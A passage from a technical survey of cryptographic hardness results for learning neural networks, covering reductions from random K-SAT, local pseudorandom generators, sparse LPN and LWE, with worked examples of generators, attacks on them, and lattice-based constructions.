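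This is enough for convolutional networks with random weights. In a fully connected network, however, every neuron takes the whole input. Each neuron in our original network uses only its own clause, so its weights on all the other clauses are 0, and multiplying them by z leaves them at 0. Daniely and Vardi therefore replace z with a random matrix that mixes the corresponding coordinates of all the clauses. For each coordinate, the weights of the m neurons form an m-by-m matrix with the same number, 1 or −1, along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying it by the random matrix gives either the random matrix or its negative, so all the new weights are random and independent. They transform the inputs by the inverse of the transposed random matrix to compensate.

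The argument shows that more than a quarter of the networks are hard. Suppose a learner worked on only 1% of them. We could draw 500 sets of random numbers, run the learner on each version of the data, and test every resulting rule on the full list of examples. At least one attempt would succeed with probability above 99%, so this learner would also contradict the K-SAT assumption.

### Which properties could still help

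The theorem also implies that no property of the weights shared by at least 90% of random networks can make learning easy by itself. If an efficient algorithm could learn each network that has such a property with 90% probability, it would succeed on a random network with probability at least 81%, which is more than the 75% that the theorem rules out.

One natural candidate is that the hidden neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 inputs and independent normal weights, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is typically around 0.01, so nearly all random networks of this size have the property. Ohad Shamir had earlier shown, also under the K-SAT assumption, that linearly independent weight vectors are not enough for efficient learning by algorithms that behave the same way after any linear transformation of the inputs. Daniely and Vardi's theorem covers every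 efficient algorithm, including standard gradient descent, which Shamir's result does not cover.

Rare properties of the weights might still help with learning, and Daniely and Vardi suggest looking for "unnatural" ones, which random weights almost never have. The weights in their theorem belong to the target network, which the learner is trying to imitate, and a trained network could well have properties that random weights lack.

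The theorem does not require extremely large inputs. Dividing by a small z can produce large numbers, but for independent normal weights with standard deviation σ, Daniely and Vardi keep every input vector shorter than n^ε/σ for any constant ε > 0. For convolutional networks whose weights follow the Xavier distribution, commonly used to initialize networks in practice, inputs of length √n are enough, which is the length of a vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. These networks have more than log² n hidden neurons, but at most on the order of n.

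However, the proof makes the weights random by dividing the inputs by the same random numbers, so the input distribution depends on the network's weights. The proof does not show that a random network is hard to learn when the inputs come from a distribution that does not depend on its weights, such as a standard Gaussian.

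## Local pseudorandom generators and networks with few neurons

Under the K-SAT assumption, networks are hard to learn once the number of hidden neurons grows faster than log n. A different assumption concerns local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. It implies hardness for any number of hidden neurons that grows with n, however slowly, and also gives hardness on Gaussian inputs.

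### Goldreich's generator

Oded Goldreich proposed the construction in 2000 as a candidate one-way function. It has a secret seed x of n bits, a public predicate P on k bits, and a public list of m hyperedges. A hyperedge is an ordered list of k different seed positions, and all the hyperedges together form a hypergraph. To compute output bit i, we apply P to the seed bits at the positions in hyperedge i. The constant k is the generator's locality. One well-studied predicate has k = 5:

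P(z₁, …, z₅) = z₁ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ z₃ ⊕ (z₄ ∧ z₅),

where ⊕ means XOR and ∧ means AND. With the eight-bit seed 10110010, four hyperedges give these outputs:

| Hyperedge | Seed bits | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7, 2, 1, 4) | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 | 1 |
| (5, 1, 8, 3, 6) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 | 1 |
| (4, 6, 1, 7, 2) | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 | 0 |
| (2, 8, 5, 4, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 | 1 |

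An attacker sees the hyperedges and the outputs but not the seed. The generator has polynomial stretch if m = n^s for some constant s > 1. With s = 1.4, for example, 1,000 seed bits produce about 15,800 output bits.

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, assume the following:

For every constant s > 1, there is a predicate P on a constant number of bits such that no efficient algorithm, given a random hypergraph, has an advantage above 1/3 in distinguishing the n^s output bits for a random seed from n^s coin tosses.

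The advantage is the difference between the algorithm's probabilities of answering "pseudorandom" in the two cases. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to be negligible, so the security assumed here is weaker than usual.

Each output bit is a constraint on the seed, so the assumption resembles the hardness of refuting random formulas. If the bits come from the generator, some seed satisfies all the constraints, but if they are coin tosses, almost certainly none does, because the generator can produce at most 2^n of the 2^m possible strings. A refutation algorithm for these constraints would therefore break the generator. The converse need not hold, because a distinguisher only has to recognize outputs of a random seed. The generator assumption is stronger in this respect, but it needs only one good predicate for each s. The 2014 assumption covered nearly all predicates at once, so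 a single counterexample disproved it.

The generator's main advantage for learning is that its constraints supply examples of both labels. A satisfying assignment makes every clause of a K-SAT formula true, so Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had to combine clauses into long lists to get a mixture of labels. With the generator, each hyperedge and its output bit already form a labelled example.

### From a secret seed to a small network

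A learner for DNF formulas needs bit strings as input, so Daniely and Vardi encode each hyperedge as k slices of n bits. Slice j has a single 0, at the j-th position the hyperedge lists, and 1s elsewhere. The seed then determines a DNF formula with one term for each k-bit pattern that P accepts. The term for a pattern b checks that the seed bits at the listed positions are exactly b. It does this by taking the AND, for every j, of the bits in slice j at positions where the seed differs from b_j. If all of those bits are 1, the only 0 in slice j must be at a position where the seed agrees with b_j.

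Suppose that the seed is 1101 and P is the XOR of two bits, which accepts the patterns 10 and 01. If a₁, …, a₄ and b₁, …, b₄ are the two slices, the formula is

(a₃ AND b₁ AND b₂ AND b₄) OR (a₁ AND a₂ AND a₄ AND b₃).

The hyperedge (2, 3) becomes 1011 1101, which satisfies the first term. This is correct because the second and third seed bits are 1 and 0, so their XOR is 1. The hyperedge (4, 1) becomes 1110 0111, which satisfies neither term. This is also correct because the XOR of the fourth and first seed bits is 0.

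The formula has at most 2^k terms, regardless of seed length. The five-bit predicate above accepts 16 of the 32 patterns, so a 16-term DNF formula describes any seed.

An efficient learner for such formulas would break the generator, because its rule would predict unseen output bits much better than chance. A learner that reads more examples requires a longer list, and therefore a larger s and possibly a larger k, but both are constants for any one polynomial-time learner. A number of terms that grows without bound as n grows, written ω(1), eventually exceeds 2^k. Under this assumption, DNF formulas with ω(1) terms are therefore hard to learn. DNF formulas with a constant number of terms are easy to learn, so no theorem can improve on this number.

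Each term also becomes one ReLU neuron. The seed bits at the listed positions match only one pattern, so at most one neuron outputs 1 and the rest output 0. The output neuron can add them up. Depth-2 ReLU networks with ω(1) hidden neurons are therefore hard to learn, even without the nonlinear output function that the K-SAT result needed. Intersections of ω(1) halfspaces are hard to learn too.

The constants in this argument can be very large. A general attack described below shows that a generator with n^10 output bits needs locality k of at least 30, so 2^k is at least about a billion. The theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the whole class, but it gives little information about networks with, say, 100 hidden neurons.

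### Gaussian inputs

The inputs in this proof are encodings of hyperedges, which are unusual bit strings. Daniely and Vardi also prove hardness on ordinary distributions by hiding the hyperedges among random inputs.

Suppose each input bit is independently 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. A random input then has exactly one 0 in each of the first k slices with probability about e^(−k), or one in 148 for k = 5. When such an input encodes a hyperedge, the reduction replaces that hyperedge with the next one from the generator's list and uses the corresponding output bit as the label. Swapping one random hyperedge for another does not change the distribution. All other inputs get the label 1. The DNF formula needs about kn²/2 extra terms to recognize these inputs, for example terms that check for two 0s in one slice.

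The reduction requires the learner to have an error of at most 1/n, so for large n it must predict labels accurately even on the small share of inputs that contain hyperedges. If those labels are uniformly random, every rule gets about half of them wrong. DNF formulas with n^ε terms are therefore hard to learn on this distribution, for any constant ε > 0. The formula can have so few terms because the reduction can add irrelevant input bits until kn² is a small power of the input length.

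For uniformly random bits, the proof represents each position in a hyperedge as a binary number. Nearly every bit string then encodes a hyperedge, so even weak learning is hard. Decoding the binary numbers takes an extra layer, so this result holds for depth-3 circuits. Kharitonov's earlier theorem for uniform inputs required a larger, unspecified constant depth. A similar construction shows that finite automata are hard to learn on uniform inputs, which answers a question Leonard Pitt asked in 1989.

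Gaussian inputs are real numbers, so the network must convert them into bits. Let c be the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability 1/n, about −3.09 for n = 1,000. The network maps coordinates below c to 0 and all others to 1, which gives exactly the distribution described above. To convert bits into Gaussian inputs, the reduction replaces each 0 with a Gaussian sample below c and each 1 with one above c.

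A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at c, but two ReLU neurons can compute a steep ramp from 0 at c to 1 at c + 1/n². If an input has a coordinate on the ramp, the network might compute the wrong bits. The target therefore has three parts that feed the output neuron. One computes the predicate, another detects inputs that do not encode hyperedges, and the third detects coordinates near the ramp. If either detector's output is large, the network outputs 0. Inputs with a coordinate on the ramp are rare, about one in 59,000 when n = 1,000 and k = 5.

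Depth-3 ReLU networks with n^ε hidden neurons are provably hard to learn on standard Gaussian inputs if the assumption about local pseudorandom generators holds.

### Adding noise to the weights

The weights of these hard networks are carefully arranged, so small random changes might make the networks easy to learn. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2004, tests this. An adversary chooses a network, and then independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ is added to every weight and bias. The learner sees examples labelled by the changed network. It must succeed with probability at least 3/4 over the noise and its own coin tosses, and its running time may be polynomial in 1/τ.

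This approach works for networks with one hidden layer. In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that learns them on Gaussian inputs if the weight matrix is non-degenerate, which roughly means that no neuron's weight vector is close to a linear combination of the others. Adding a little random noise to any matrix makes it non-degenerate with high probability, so the algorithm also works in the smoothed setting.

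Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) show in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that this does not extend to depth-3 networks. Under the same assumption about local generators, these networks remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even after noise has changed the weights.

The reduction has to label its examples according to the changed network, but some of that network's weights depend on the secret seed. Daniely and colleagues solve this problem by leaving a margin for error. Away from the ramps, the second-layer neurons that decide the label come in groups where either every neuron receives an input of at most −1, or at least one receives an input of 2 or more. They choose τ small enough that the noise almost certainly changes no neuron's input by more than 1/2. Then in the first case every neuron still outputs exactly 0, and in the second at least one neuron still receives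 an input of at least 3/2.

The output neuron starts from a bias close to 1 and subtracts the outputs of these neurons. If all of them are off, the network outputs its noisy bias. If one fires, the result is negative before the ReLU, so the output is 0. Because the reduction adds the noise itself, it can compute both possible labels and needs only the generator's output bit to choose between them. For coordinates close to a ramp, it can compute the label from the third part of the network, which does not depend on the seed.

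Since small noise almost always makes the weight matrices non-degenerate, depth-3 networks with non-degenerate weights are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs too. Non-degenerate weights and Gaussian inputs therefore make learning possible with one hidden layer but are not enough with more layers. The Gaussian inputs are essential for learning depth-2 networks. Daniely and colleagues prove that these networks remain hard to learn with noisy weights if the inputs are biased random bits plus Gaussian noise.

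| Network | Weights | Inputs | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Worst-case plus noise, or non-degenerate | Gaussian | Exists |
| Depth 2 | Worst-case plus noise | Biased random bits plus noise | None if local generators exist |
| Depth 3 | Worst-case plus noise, or non-degenerate | Gaussian | None if local generators exist |

The depth-3 networks have a ReLU at the output, and without it the same proof needs a fourth layer. The noise is small compared with the weights, which can be as large as n³, so these theorems do not cover networks with completely random weights on Gaussian inputs.

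### Attacks on local generators

All of these results depend on finding a secure predicate. A plain XOR is insecure because Gaussian elimination recovers the seed. Cryan and Miltersen showed that generators with locality 3 cannot produce many more bits than they receive, and Mossel and colleagues extended this to locality 4. The five-bit predicate above therefore has the smallest locality that could give polynomial stretch.

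*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2025) surveys the known attacks. The simplest use correlations between an output and one or two seed bits. For example, if P is the majority of three bits, it agrees with each of its inputs 75% of the time. Two outputs that share a seed bit therefore agree with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2. With a million seed bits, around 1,000 outputs have a good chance of including such a pair.

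The five-bit predicate resists this attack because it is uncorrelated with any one or two of its inputs. However, it equals z₁ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ z₃ whenever the AND is 0, which happens 75% of the time. Among about n^1.5 outputs, roughly n pairs share two of these three positions. XORing the two outputs in such a pair cancels the shared bits and leaves a noisy equation in just two seed bits, which is correct with probability 5/8. Efficient algorithms can solve large systems of such equations. For a million seed bits, this approach needs about a billion outputs.

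A predicate can avoid correlations with short XORs, but only if it has a low algebraic degree, which makes it vulnerable to linear algebra. By combining the two attacks, Benny Applebaum showed in 2016 that about

n^(½·⌊2k/3⌋)

outputs are always enough to recover the seed, whatever the predicate. For k = 5 this is n^1.5. In 2014 O'Donnell and Witmer gave evidence that the five-bit predicate is secure almost up to this limit. They proved that with n^1.499 outputs it resists all linear tests and a wide class of semidefinite programming algorithms.

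One might try to get more stretch by adding more bits to both the XOR and the AND. Applebaum and Lovett showed that no predicate of this form is secure with n^2.01 outputs. Suppose that the output is y and w is one of the bits in the AND. Then

(1 ⊕ w) · (y ⊕ the XOR part) = 0,

because the AND is 0 whenever w is 0. This equation has degree 2, however many bits the AND contains. An attacker can treat each product of two seed bits as a separate unknown and use linear algebra. For n = 1,000 there are about 500,000 unknowns, and n^2.01 outputs give more than a million equations.

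For n^s outputs, a predicate therefore has to meet two conditions:

- It must have no correlation with the XOR of any small set of its inputs, where "small" grows in proportion to s. Cryptographers call this resilience.
- Its algebraic degree must grow in proportion to s, and must remain that high even after an attacker fixes a number of inputs proportional to s.

Applebaum and Lovett proposed a predicate called XOR-MAJ, which XORs some of its input bits with the majority value of the rest. They conjectured that it is secure for n^s outputs if the XOR part has at least 5s bits and the majority part has more than 36s. For n² outputs, this means 10 bits in the XOR part and 73 in the majority part. Daniely and Vardi reported in 2021 that XOR-MAJ resisted all known attacks. Later work found that it does not have the best combination of resilience and resistance to algebraic attacks, and experimentally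 found better predicates on up to 12 bits. This is a reason to prefer other predicates in practice, but it does not break XOR-MAJ.

Subexponential-time algorithms can distinguish the output of any local generator from random bits if the generator stretches its seed by more than a constant factor. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 can also invert local generators, since a constraint on k bits can be written as an AND of at most 2^k clauses. All these algorithms take more than polynomial time, so they don't contradict Daniely and Vardi's assumption.

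### Evidence from inverting the generator

A weaker assumption, that the seed is hard to find, also supports this one. Finding the seed might be much harder than noticing that the output is not random. But in 2013 Applebaum proved that if finding the seed is hard for a generator with enough outputs, then a generator with fewer outputs is pseudorandom. The proof requires a sensitive predicate, one with an input bit that always changes the predicate's output when flipped.

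Tan and Vasudevan removed this requirement. They turn any distinguisher for m outputs with advantage ε into an algorithm that recovers a valid seed from m·(n/ε)² outputs, up to logarithmic factors, with probability proportional to ε. For constant ε, if no efficient algorithm can invert the function from slightly more than n^(s+2) outputs, its first n^s outputs are pseudorandom in the sense that the learning theorems need.

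The method tests whether two seed bits, at positions a and b, are equal. It replaces each occurrence of a or b in the hypergraph with one of the two, chosen by a coin toss. The outputs still fit the new hypergraph perfectly if the two seed bits are equal, but some no longer fit if the bits differ. After about n log n such changes with random pairs of positions, the hypergraph has almost no connection with the outputs, so the distinguisher's input looks like pure noise. The distinguisher's behaviour must therefore change noticeably at some step. Stopping at a random step and then applying the change to positions 1 and i makes it possible to test whether seed bits 1 and i are equal. Repeating this for every i reveals the whole seed except the value of the first bit, which can be guessed.

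### A constant number of neurons

For networks with a constant number of hidden neurons, Daniely and Vardi use the XOR-MAJ predicate. Its locality is large, so a DNF formula with one term per accepted pattern would be enormous, but a few halfspaces can compute the same predicate.

Let u be the number of 1s among the seed bits in the XOR part. Let h be the number of 1s among the l bits in the majority part, minus ⌊l/2⌋, so that h is positive exactly when the majority is 1. For each possible value i of u, they use one condition:

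l·(u − i)² + h > 0 if i is even,

l·(u − i)² + 1 − h > 0 if i is odd.

If u differs from i, the squared term is large enough to make the condition true. If u equals i, the condition depends only on the majority, as the predicate does once the value of the XOR is known. All the conditions therefore hold exactly when XOR-MAJ outputs 1. They are quadratic in the bits that mark a hyperedge's positions, so they become halfspaces if the input also lists all products of two bits.

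The products increase the input length to about N = 2n². If the XOR part has k bits, Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture gives n^(k/5) secure outputs, which is about N^(k/10). A learner that needs fewer examples would break the generator. Daniely and Vardi conclude that learning intersections of k halfspaces takes time at least about N^(k/11). For ReLU networks with k hidden neurons, the bound is N^(k/21), because each condition uses two neurons. Learning a network with 210 hidden neurons would thus require time N^10.

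These were the first lower bounds for improper learning with a constant number of halfspaces or neurons. But the bound for two halfspaces is only N^(2/11), less than the time it takes to read one example, so it does not rule out an efficient algorithm.

### Hiding a few relevant variables

Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's 2010 encryption schemes also use a local generator. If these schemes are secure, it is hard to learn juntas, which are functions that depend on only a few of their variables. Each example is a whole output string, whereas in Daniely and Vardi's work each example is a single hyperedge. The hypergraph is fixed and contains a hidden group of O(log n) hyperedges that involve unusually few seed bits. For instance, if 20 hyperedges involve only 15 seed bits, their outputs can take at most 2^15 of the 2^20 possible values, so random bits match one of these values with probability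 at most 1/32. Someone who knows the hidden group can distinguish most random strings from the generator's output by checking those 20 bits.

A learner has to find this rule from labelled strings. The result assumes that the generator is secure and that no efficient algorithm can detect an unusually dense group of hyperedges in a random hypergraph. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, notes that many researchers still considered the hardness of juntas an open problem because these assumptions were less established than others. The paper derives the hardness of juntas from lattice problems instead.

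As DNF formulas, these juntas have polynomially many terms with only O(log n) variables each. Daniely and Vardi's formulas have far fewer terms, but a typical term contains about half of the input bits, so neither result implies the other.

### Sparse noisy parities

More recently, Applebaum, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Structured-Seed Local Pseudorandom Generators and Their Applications*, derived the hardness of DNF formulas from sparse learning parity with noise (sparse LPN). An instance consists of many linear equations in a secret x,

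b = Ax + e (mod 2),

where each row of A has exactly c ones, for a constant c of at least 3, and e is a noise vector that contains few ones. Each equation gives the XOR of c secret bits, and the noise makes a small share of the answers wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find x. Michael Alekhnovich proposed it in 2003, in the form that the answers look random. Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Logarithmic-Depth Pseudorandom Functions from Well-Founded Code-Based Assumptions*, also build cryptography on it.

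Sparse LPN is almost a local generator, since each answer depends on only c bits of x and one bit of noise. But the noise is hard to generate locally. A local function can output 1 with probability 2^(−j) by taking the AND of j fresh random bits, but generating the noise this way uses more random bits than the generator outputs.

Applebaum and colleagues avoid this by preparing the noise in advance and storing it compressed. Suppose that a block of a million noise bits contains a single 1. They write its position as three coordinates in a cube with side 100, and store each coordinate as a string of 100 bits with one 1. This takes 300 bits instead of a million. Each noise bit is the AND of three stored bits, one from each string. Every output is then the XOR of c secret bits and one small AND, much like the five-bit predicate. The seed is no longer uniformly random, so they call it a structured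 seed, but the learning results do not require a uniform seed.

The theorem shows that DNF formulas with ω(1) terms are hard to learn if sparse LPN is hard with fewer than n² equations. One version uses n^(2−2/c) equations, or n^1.5 for c = 4. The attack that looks for pairs of equations with shared variables needs about n^(c/2) equations, or n² for c = 4.

The noise rate in this assumption decreases as n grows, which can help an attacker. If only one equation in n is wrong, n randomly chosen equations are all correct with probability about 37%, and Gaussian elimination then recovers much of the secret. The assumption therefore needs a noise rate above 1/n. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) covers attacks in the low-noise case.

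Standard LPN, in which the noisy linear equations are not sparse, is also connected to learning. Cryptographers have studied it for decades, and the best known algorithms take nearly exponential time. Applebaum and colleagues report a later result that if solving standard LPN takes subexponential time, no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas with exp((log log n)^(ω(1))) terms. The number of terms can be only slightly more than any fixed power of log n.

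## Lattice problems and networks with Gaussian inputs

Learning parity with noise uses equations modulo 2. In 2005 Oded Regev studied the same problem modulo a larger number q, under the name learning with errors (LWE). He proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give efficient quantum algorithms for certain lattice problems on every instance. Nobody has proved a similar worst-case guarantee for random K-SAT formulas or local generators. The assumption that LWE is hard implies hardness results for learning networks with standard Gaussian inputs and for learning functions that depend on very few variables.

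### Noisy equations modulo q

An LWE instance hides a secret vector s of n numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each equation consists of a random vector a and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q),

where ⟨a, s⟩ is the inner product a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. An attacker has to tell such pairs from pairs in which b is uniformly random. With q = 13 and the secret (4, 7), four equations might be:

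| a | ⟨a, s⟩ mod 13 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| (10, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 11) | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| (1, 8) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The attacker sees only the first and last columns. Without errors, the first two equations would give the secret. The error in the first equation changes their solution to (1, 9), which is wrong in both positions. This solution fails the third equation, since 6·1 + 11·9 leaves remainder 1, far from 9. Checking a proposed secret is therefore easy, but there are q^n candidates. In larger instances, Gaussian elimination multiplies equations by numbers up to q, and the errors grow until the secret can't be recovered.

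The difficulty depends heavily on the size of the errors. If every error is 0 or 1, each equation implies that

(b − ⟨a, s⟩)·(b − ⟨a, s⟩ − 1) = 0 (mod q).

Treating every product of two secret entries as a separate unknown turns this into a linear equation in about n²/2 unknowns. Arora and Ge's version of this method takes polynomial time given on the order of n² equations, as Lin and Vasudevan (2026) note in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*. If the errors can take W different values, the degree rises to W and the number of unknowns to about n^W. Vardi uses LWE with q = n² and bell-shaped errors of width about √n. For n = 1,000, q is a million and a typical error is a few dozen, far too large for this method.

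### A guarantee from worst-case lattices

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n independent vectors, which form its basis. A lattice can contain vectors much shorter than those in its basis. For example, the vectors (7, 3) and (9, 4) generate a lattice that contains (1, 0), because 4·(7, 3) − 3·(9, 4) = (1, 0). Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but in n dimensions the known algorithms take exponential time, even to estimate the length of the shortest vector to within a factor of n^c for a constant c. This estimation problem is called GapSVP. A related problem, SIVP, is to find n independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

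Regev's reduction solves both problems on an arbitrary lattice L, given an algorithm for random LWE instances. It uses the dual lattice, which consists of all vectors whose inner product with every vector of L is an integer.

1. Generate random vectors of L from a very wide Gaussian distribution. This is easy if the width is exponentially large.
2. Use these vectors and the LWE algorithm to find the nearest dual vector to any point close to the dual lattice.
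3. Use this ability on a quantum computer to generate vectors of L from a distribution at most half as wide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vectors are short.

LWE comes in at step 2. Suppose a point x equals y + d, where y is an unknown dual vector and d is a short displacement. For a random vector v of L,

⟨v, x⟩ = ⟨v, y⟩ + ⟨v, d⟩.

The first term on the right is an integer that equals ⟨a, s⟩ modulo q, where a and s are the coordinates of v and y in their bases, reduced modulo q. Since v comes from a wide distribution, a is almost uniformly random, and ⟨v, d⟩ behaves like a small Gaussian error. Each v therefore gives a random LWE equation, even if L is as hard as possible. The LWE algorithm finds s, and a few more rounds recover all of y. The algorithm needs to work only for random secrets, because adding ⟨a, t⟩ to every b, for a random t, changes the secret from s to the random secret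 s + t.

Each time step 3 runs, it multiplies the width by √n divided by the width of the LWE errors, so the width at least halves if the errors have width 2√n or more. The guarantee therefore covers errors just large enough to defeat the algebraic attack. The final vectors are within a factor of about n·q divided by the error width of the shortest possible, which is n^2.5 for Vardi's parameters.

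The evidence for the hardness of random K-SAT is that particular families of algorithms fail on it. A new method might exploit the randomness of the formulas without helping on any other problem. In contrast, an efficient method for random LWE could be used to solve GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice, at least with the help of a quantum computer.

This still does not base hardness on P ≠ NP, because the lattice problems are not known to be NP-hard at such large approximation factors. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, 2026) cites proofs that the shortest vector problem is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor and that finding the lattice vector closest to a given point is NP-hard within a factor of n^(1/400). For n = 1,000, the second factor is about 1.02, while n^2.5 is about 30 million. The gap is unlikely to close, because Aharonov and Regev proved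 in 2005 that, once the factor reaches about √n, there are short proofs both that a lattice has a short vector and that it has none. If GapSVP were NP-complete at such factors, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### Decryption as an intersection of halfspaces

Regev also built a public-key encryption scheme from LWE. The public key is a list of LWE equations, and the private key is their secret. To encrypt a bit, Bob adds up a random subset of the equations and, if the bit is 1, adds ⌊q/2⌋ to the right-hand side of the sum. If he picks the last two equations in the table, the vectors add up to (7, 6) and the right-hand sides to 4, modulo 13. For the bit 1, he adds 6 and sends (7, 6) and 10. Alice uses the secret (4, 7) to compute ⟨(7, 6), (4, 7)⟩, which is 5 modulo 13, and subtracts it from 10 to get 5. This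 is closer to 6 than to 0, so the bit was 1.

In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that intersections of halfspaces can perform this decryption. Since an eavesdropper can encrypt random bits herself, an efficient learner for such intersections would break the scheme.

Suppose that n = 100 and q = 10,000. A ciphertext then contains 101 numbers of 14 bits each, 1,414 bits in all. Before reduction modulo q, Alice's result is a weighted sum S of these bits. She can take every weight between 0 and q − 1, so S is less than 1,414·q. The message is 1 exactly when S is far from every multiple of q, that is, when

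(S − jq)² > (q/4)² for every j from 0 to 1,414.

These 1,415 conditions are quadratic in the ciphertext bits. If the input also lists all products of two bits, about a million numbers, each condition becomes a halfspace. Adding irrelevant inputs increases the input length n until the number of halfspaces is at most n^ε, for any positive constant ε. Intersections of n^ε halfspaces are therefore hard to learn if LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. Later work used the K-SAT assumption to prove hardness for far fewer halfspaces, but without a worst-case guarantee.

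### A neuron that computes a cosine

In 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna used lattices to prove hardness on standard Gaussian inputs. Their hypothesis class consists of single neurons with a periodic output,

f(x) = cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩),

where w is an unknown vector of length 1 and γ is at least about 2√n. For n = 100 and γ = 20, the output goes through 20 full waves whenever ⟨w, x⟩ increases by 1. If ⟨w, x⟩ = 0.73, then γ⟨w, x⟩ = 14.6, and the label is cos(2π·0.6), or −0.81. The 14 complete waves leave no trace in the label, just as reduction modulo q removes multiples of q.

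The proof uses continuous LWE, a version in which x is a Gaussian vector and the right-hand side is

z = γ⟨w, x⟩ + e (mod 1).

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown that this problem, too, is as hard for quantum computers as worst-case lattice problems. The cosine of 2πz is the neuron's output with a little noise. If z is uniformly random instead, the labels are independent of the inputs, and no rule can have an expected squared error below 1/2. A learner that does noticeably better than this on the noisy neuron outputs would therefore distinguish the two cases.

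The noise can be as small as 1/n^c for any constant c, but not zero. Song, Zadik and Bruna found an efficient algorithm that recovers w from n + 1 examples if the noise is exponentially small, so that the labels are accurate to polynomially many digits. Any n + 1 vectors x in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and the corresponding numbers γ⟨w, x⟩ satisfy the same relation. Each label determines γ⟨w, x⟩ up to its sign and an unknown integer, and the lattice reduction algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász uses this relation to find the signs and integers. Earlier lower bounds had shown that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn such functions even without noise, but those bounds do not apply to lattice reduction, which is not a statistical-query method.

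### Ordinary ReLU networks

A hidden layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the cosine by a zigzag. All but about one in 16,000 inputs have ⟨w, x⟩ between −4 and 4. For γ = 20, the cosine has 160 waves in that range, and about 320 neurons are enough to approximate them. In 2024 Shuchen Li, Ilias Zadik and Manolis Zampetakis proved hardness for networks of this kind, with one hidden layer of polynomially many ReLU neurons, standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise of size 1/n^c. In continuous LWE, the error is added before the periodic function is applied, whereas label noise is added afterwards. Adding much larger Gaussian noise to the labels hides this difference.

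This is compatible with Awasthi and colleagues' efficient algorithm for learning networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm requires the neurons' weight vectors to point in clearly different directions, but in the zigzag network every weight vector is a multiple of w.

Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka removed the label noise in 2022 by using two hidden layers. They started from learning with rounding, a problem in which the right-hand side has no random error but loses its low-order digits. With q = 1,000, an inner product of 437 might become 4. Dropping the 37 hides information much as a random error would, but the same vector a always gets the same answer, so the labels follow a fixed function exactly.

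Learning with rounding is closely related to LWE. If an LWE error is at most 1, dropping the last two digits gives the same result with and without the error about 99% of the time. This argument derives the hardness of learning with rounding from LWE only if the rounding step is much larger than the errors multiplied by the number of examples, so that the two versions agree on every example. Chen and colleagues instead assume directly that learning with rounding is hard.

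In their networks, the first hidden layer converts each Gaussian coordinate into a whole number modulo q, and the second applies the periodic rounding function to the weighted sum. Inputs that fall between two whole numbers need special treatment, as in Daniely and Vardi's work with local generators. Chen and colleagues refined that technique to add only one hidden layer. The lattice attack on exact cosine labels does not work here because rounded labels contain too few digits.

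Even a single neuron is hard to learn on Gaussian inputs when the label noise is arbitrary. Vardi cites a proof by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren for agnostic learning of halfspaces and single ReLU neurons, which assumes that LWE requires subexponential time.

### Fewer halfspaces from a stronger assumption

In 2024 Stefan Tiegel proved that intersections of ω(log log N) halfspaces in N dimensions are hard to learn. For example, (log log N)² halfspaces are enough, whereas the hardness result based on the K-SAT assumption requires more than log N. Tiegel assumes that solving GapSVP or SIVP with any polynomial approximation factor takes exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

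A rough calculation with the decryption conditions shows why assuming exponential-time hardness reduces the number of halfspaces. The product of D expressions of the form (S − jq)² − (q/4)² is negative exactly when S lies in one of D forbidden intervals. One condition of degree 2D can therefore replace D quadratic ones, but the input then has to list about n^(2D) products. With n forbidden intervals and k halfspaces, D = n/k, so the input length N is about 2^((2n·log n)/k), and a learner that is polynomial in N takes time 2^(O((n·log n)/k)). This is 2^(o(n)) when k grows faster than log n, and log n is roughly log log N.

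| Result | Hypothesis class | Inputs | Labels | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov, 2006 | Intersections of n^ε halfspaces | Bit strings, worst-case distribution | Exact | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021 | One cosine neuron | Standard Gaussian | Noise of size 1/n^c | Worst-case lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm |
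| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Standard Gaussian | Exact | Learning with rounding has no polynomial-time algorithm |
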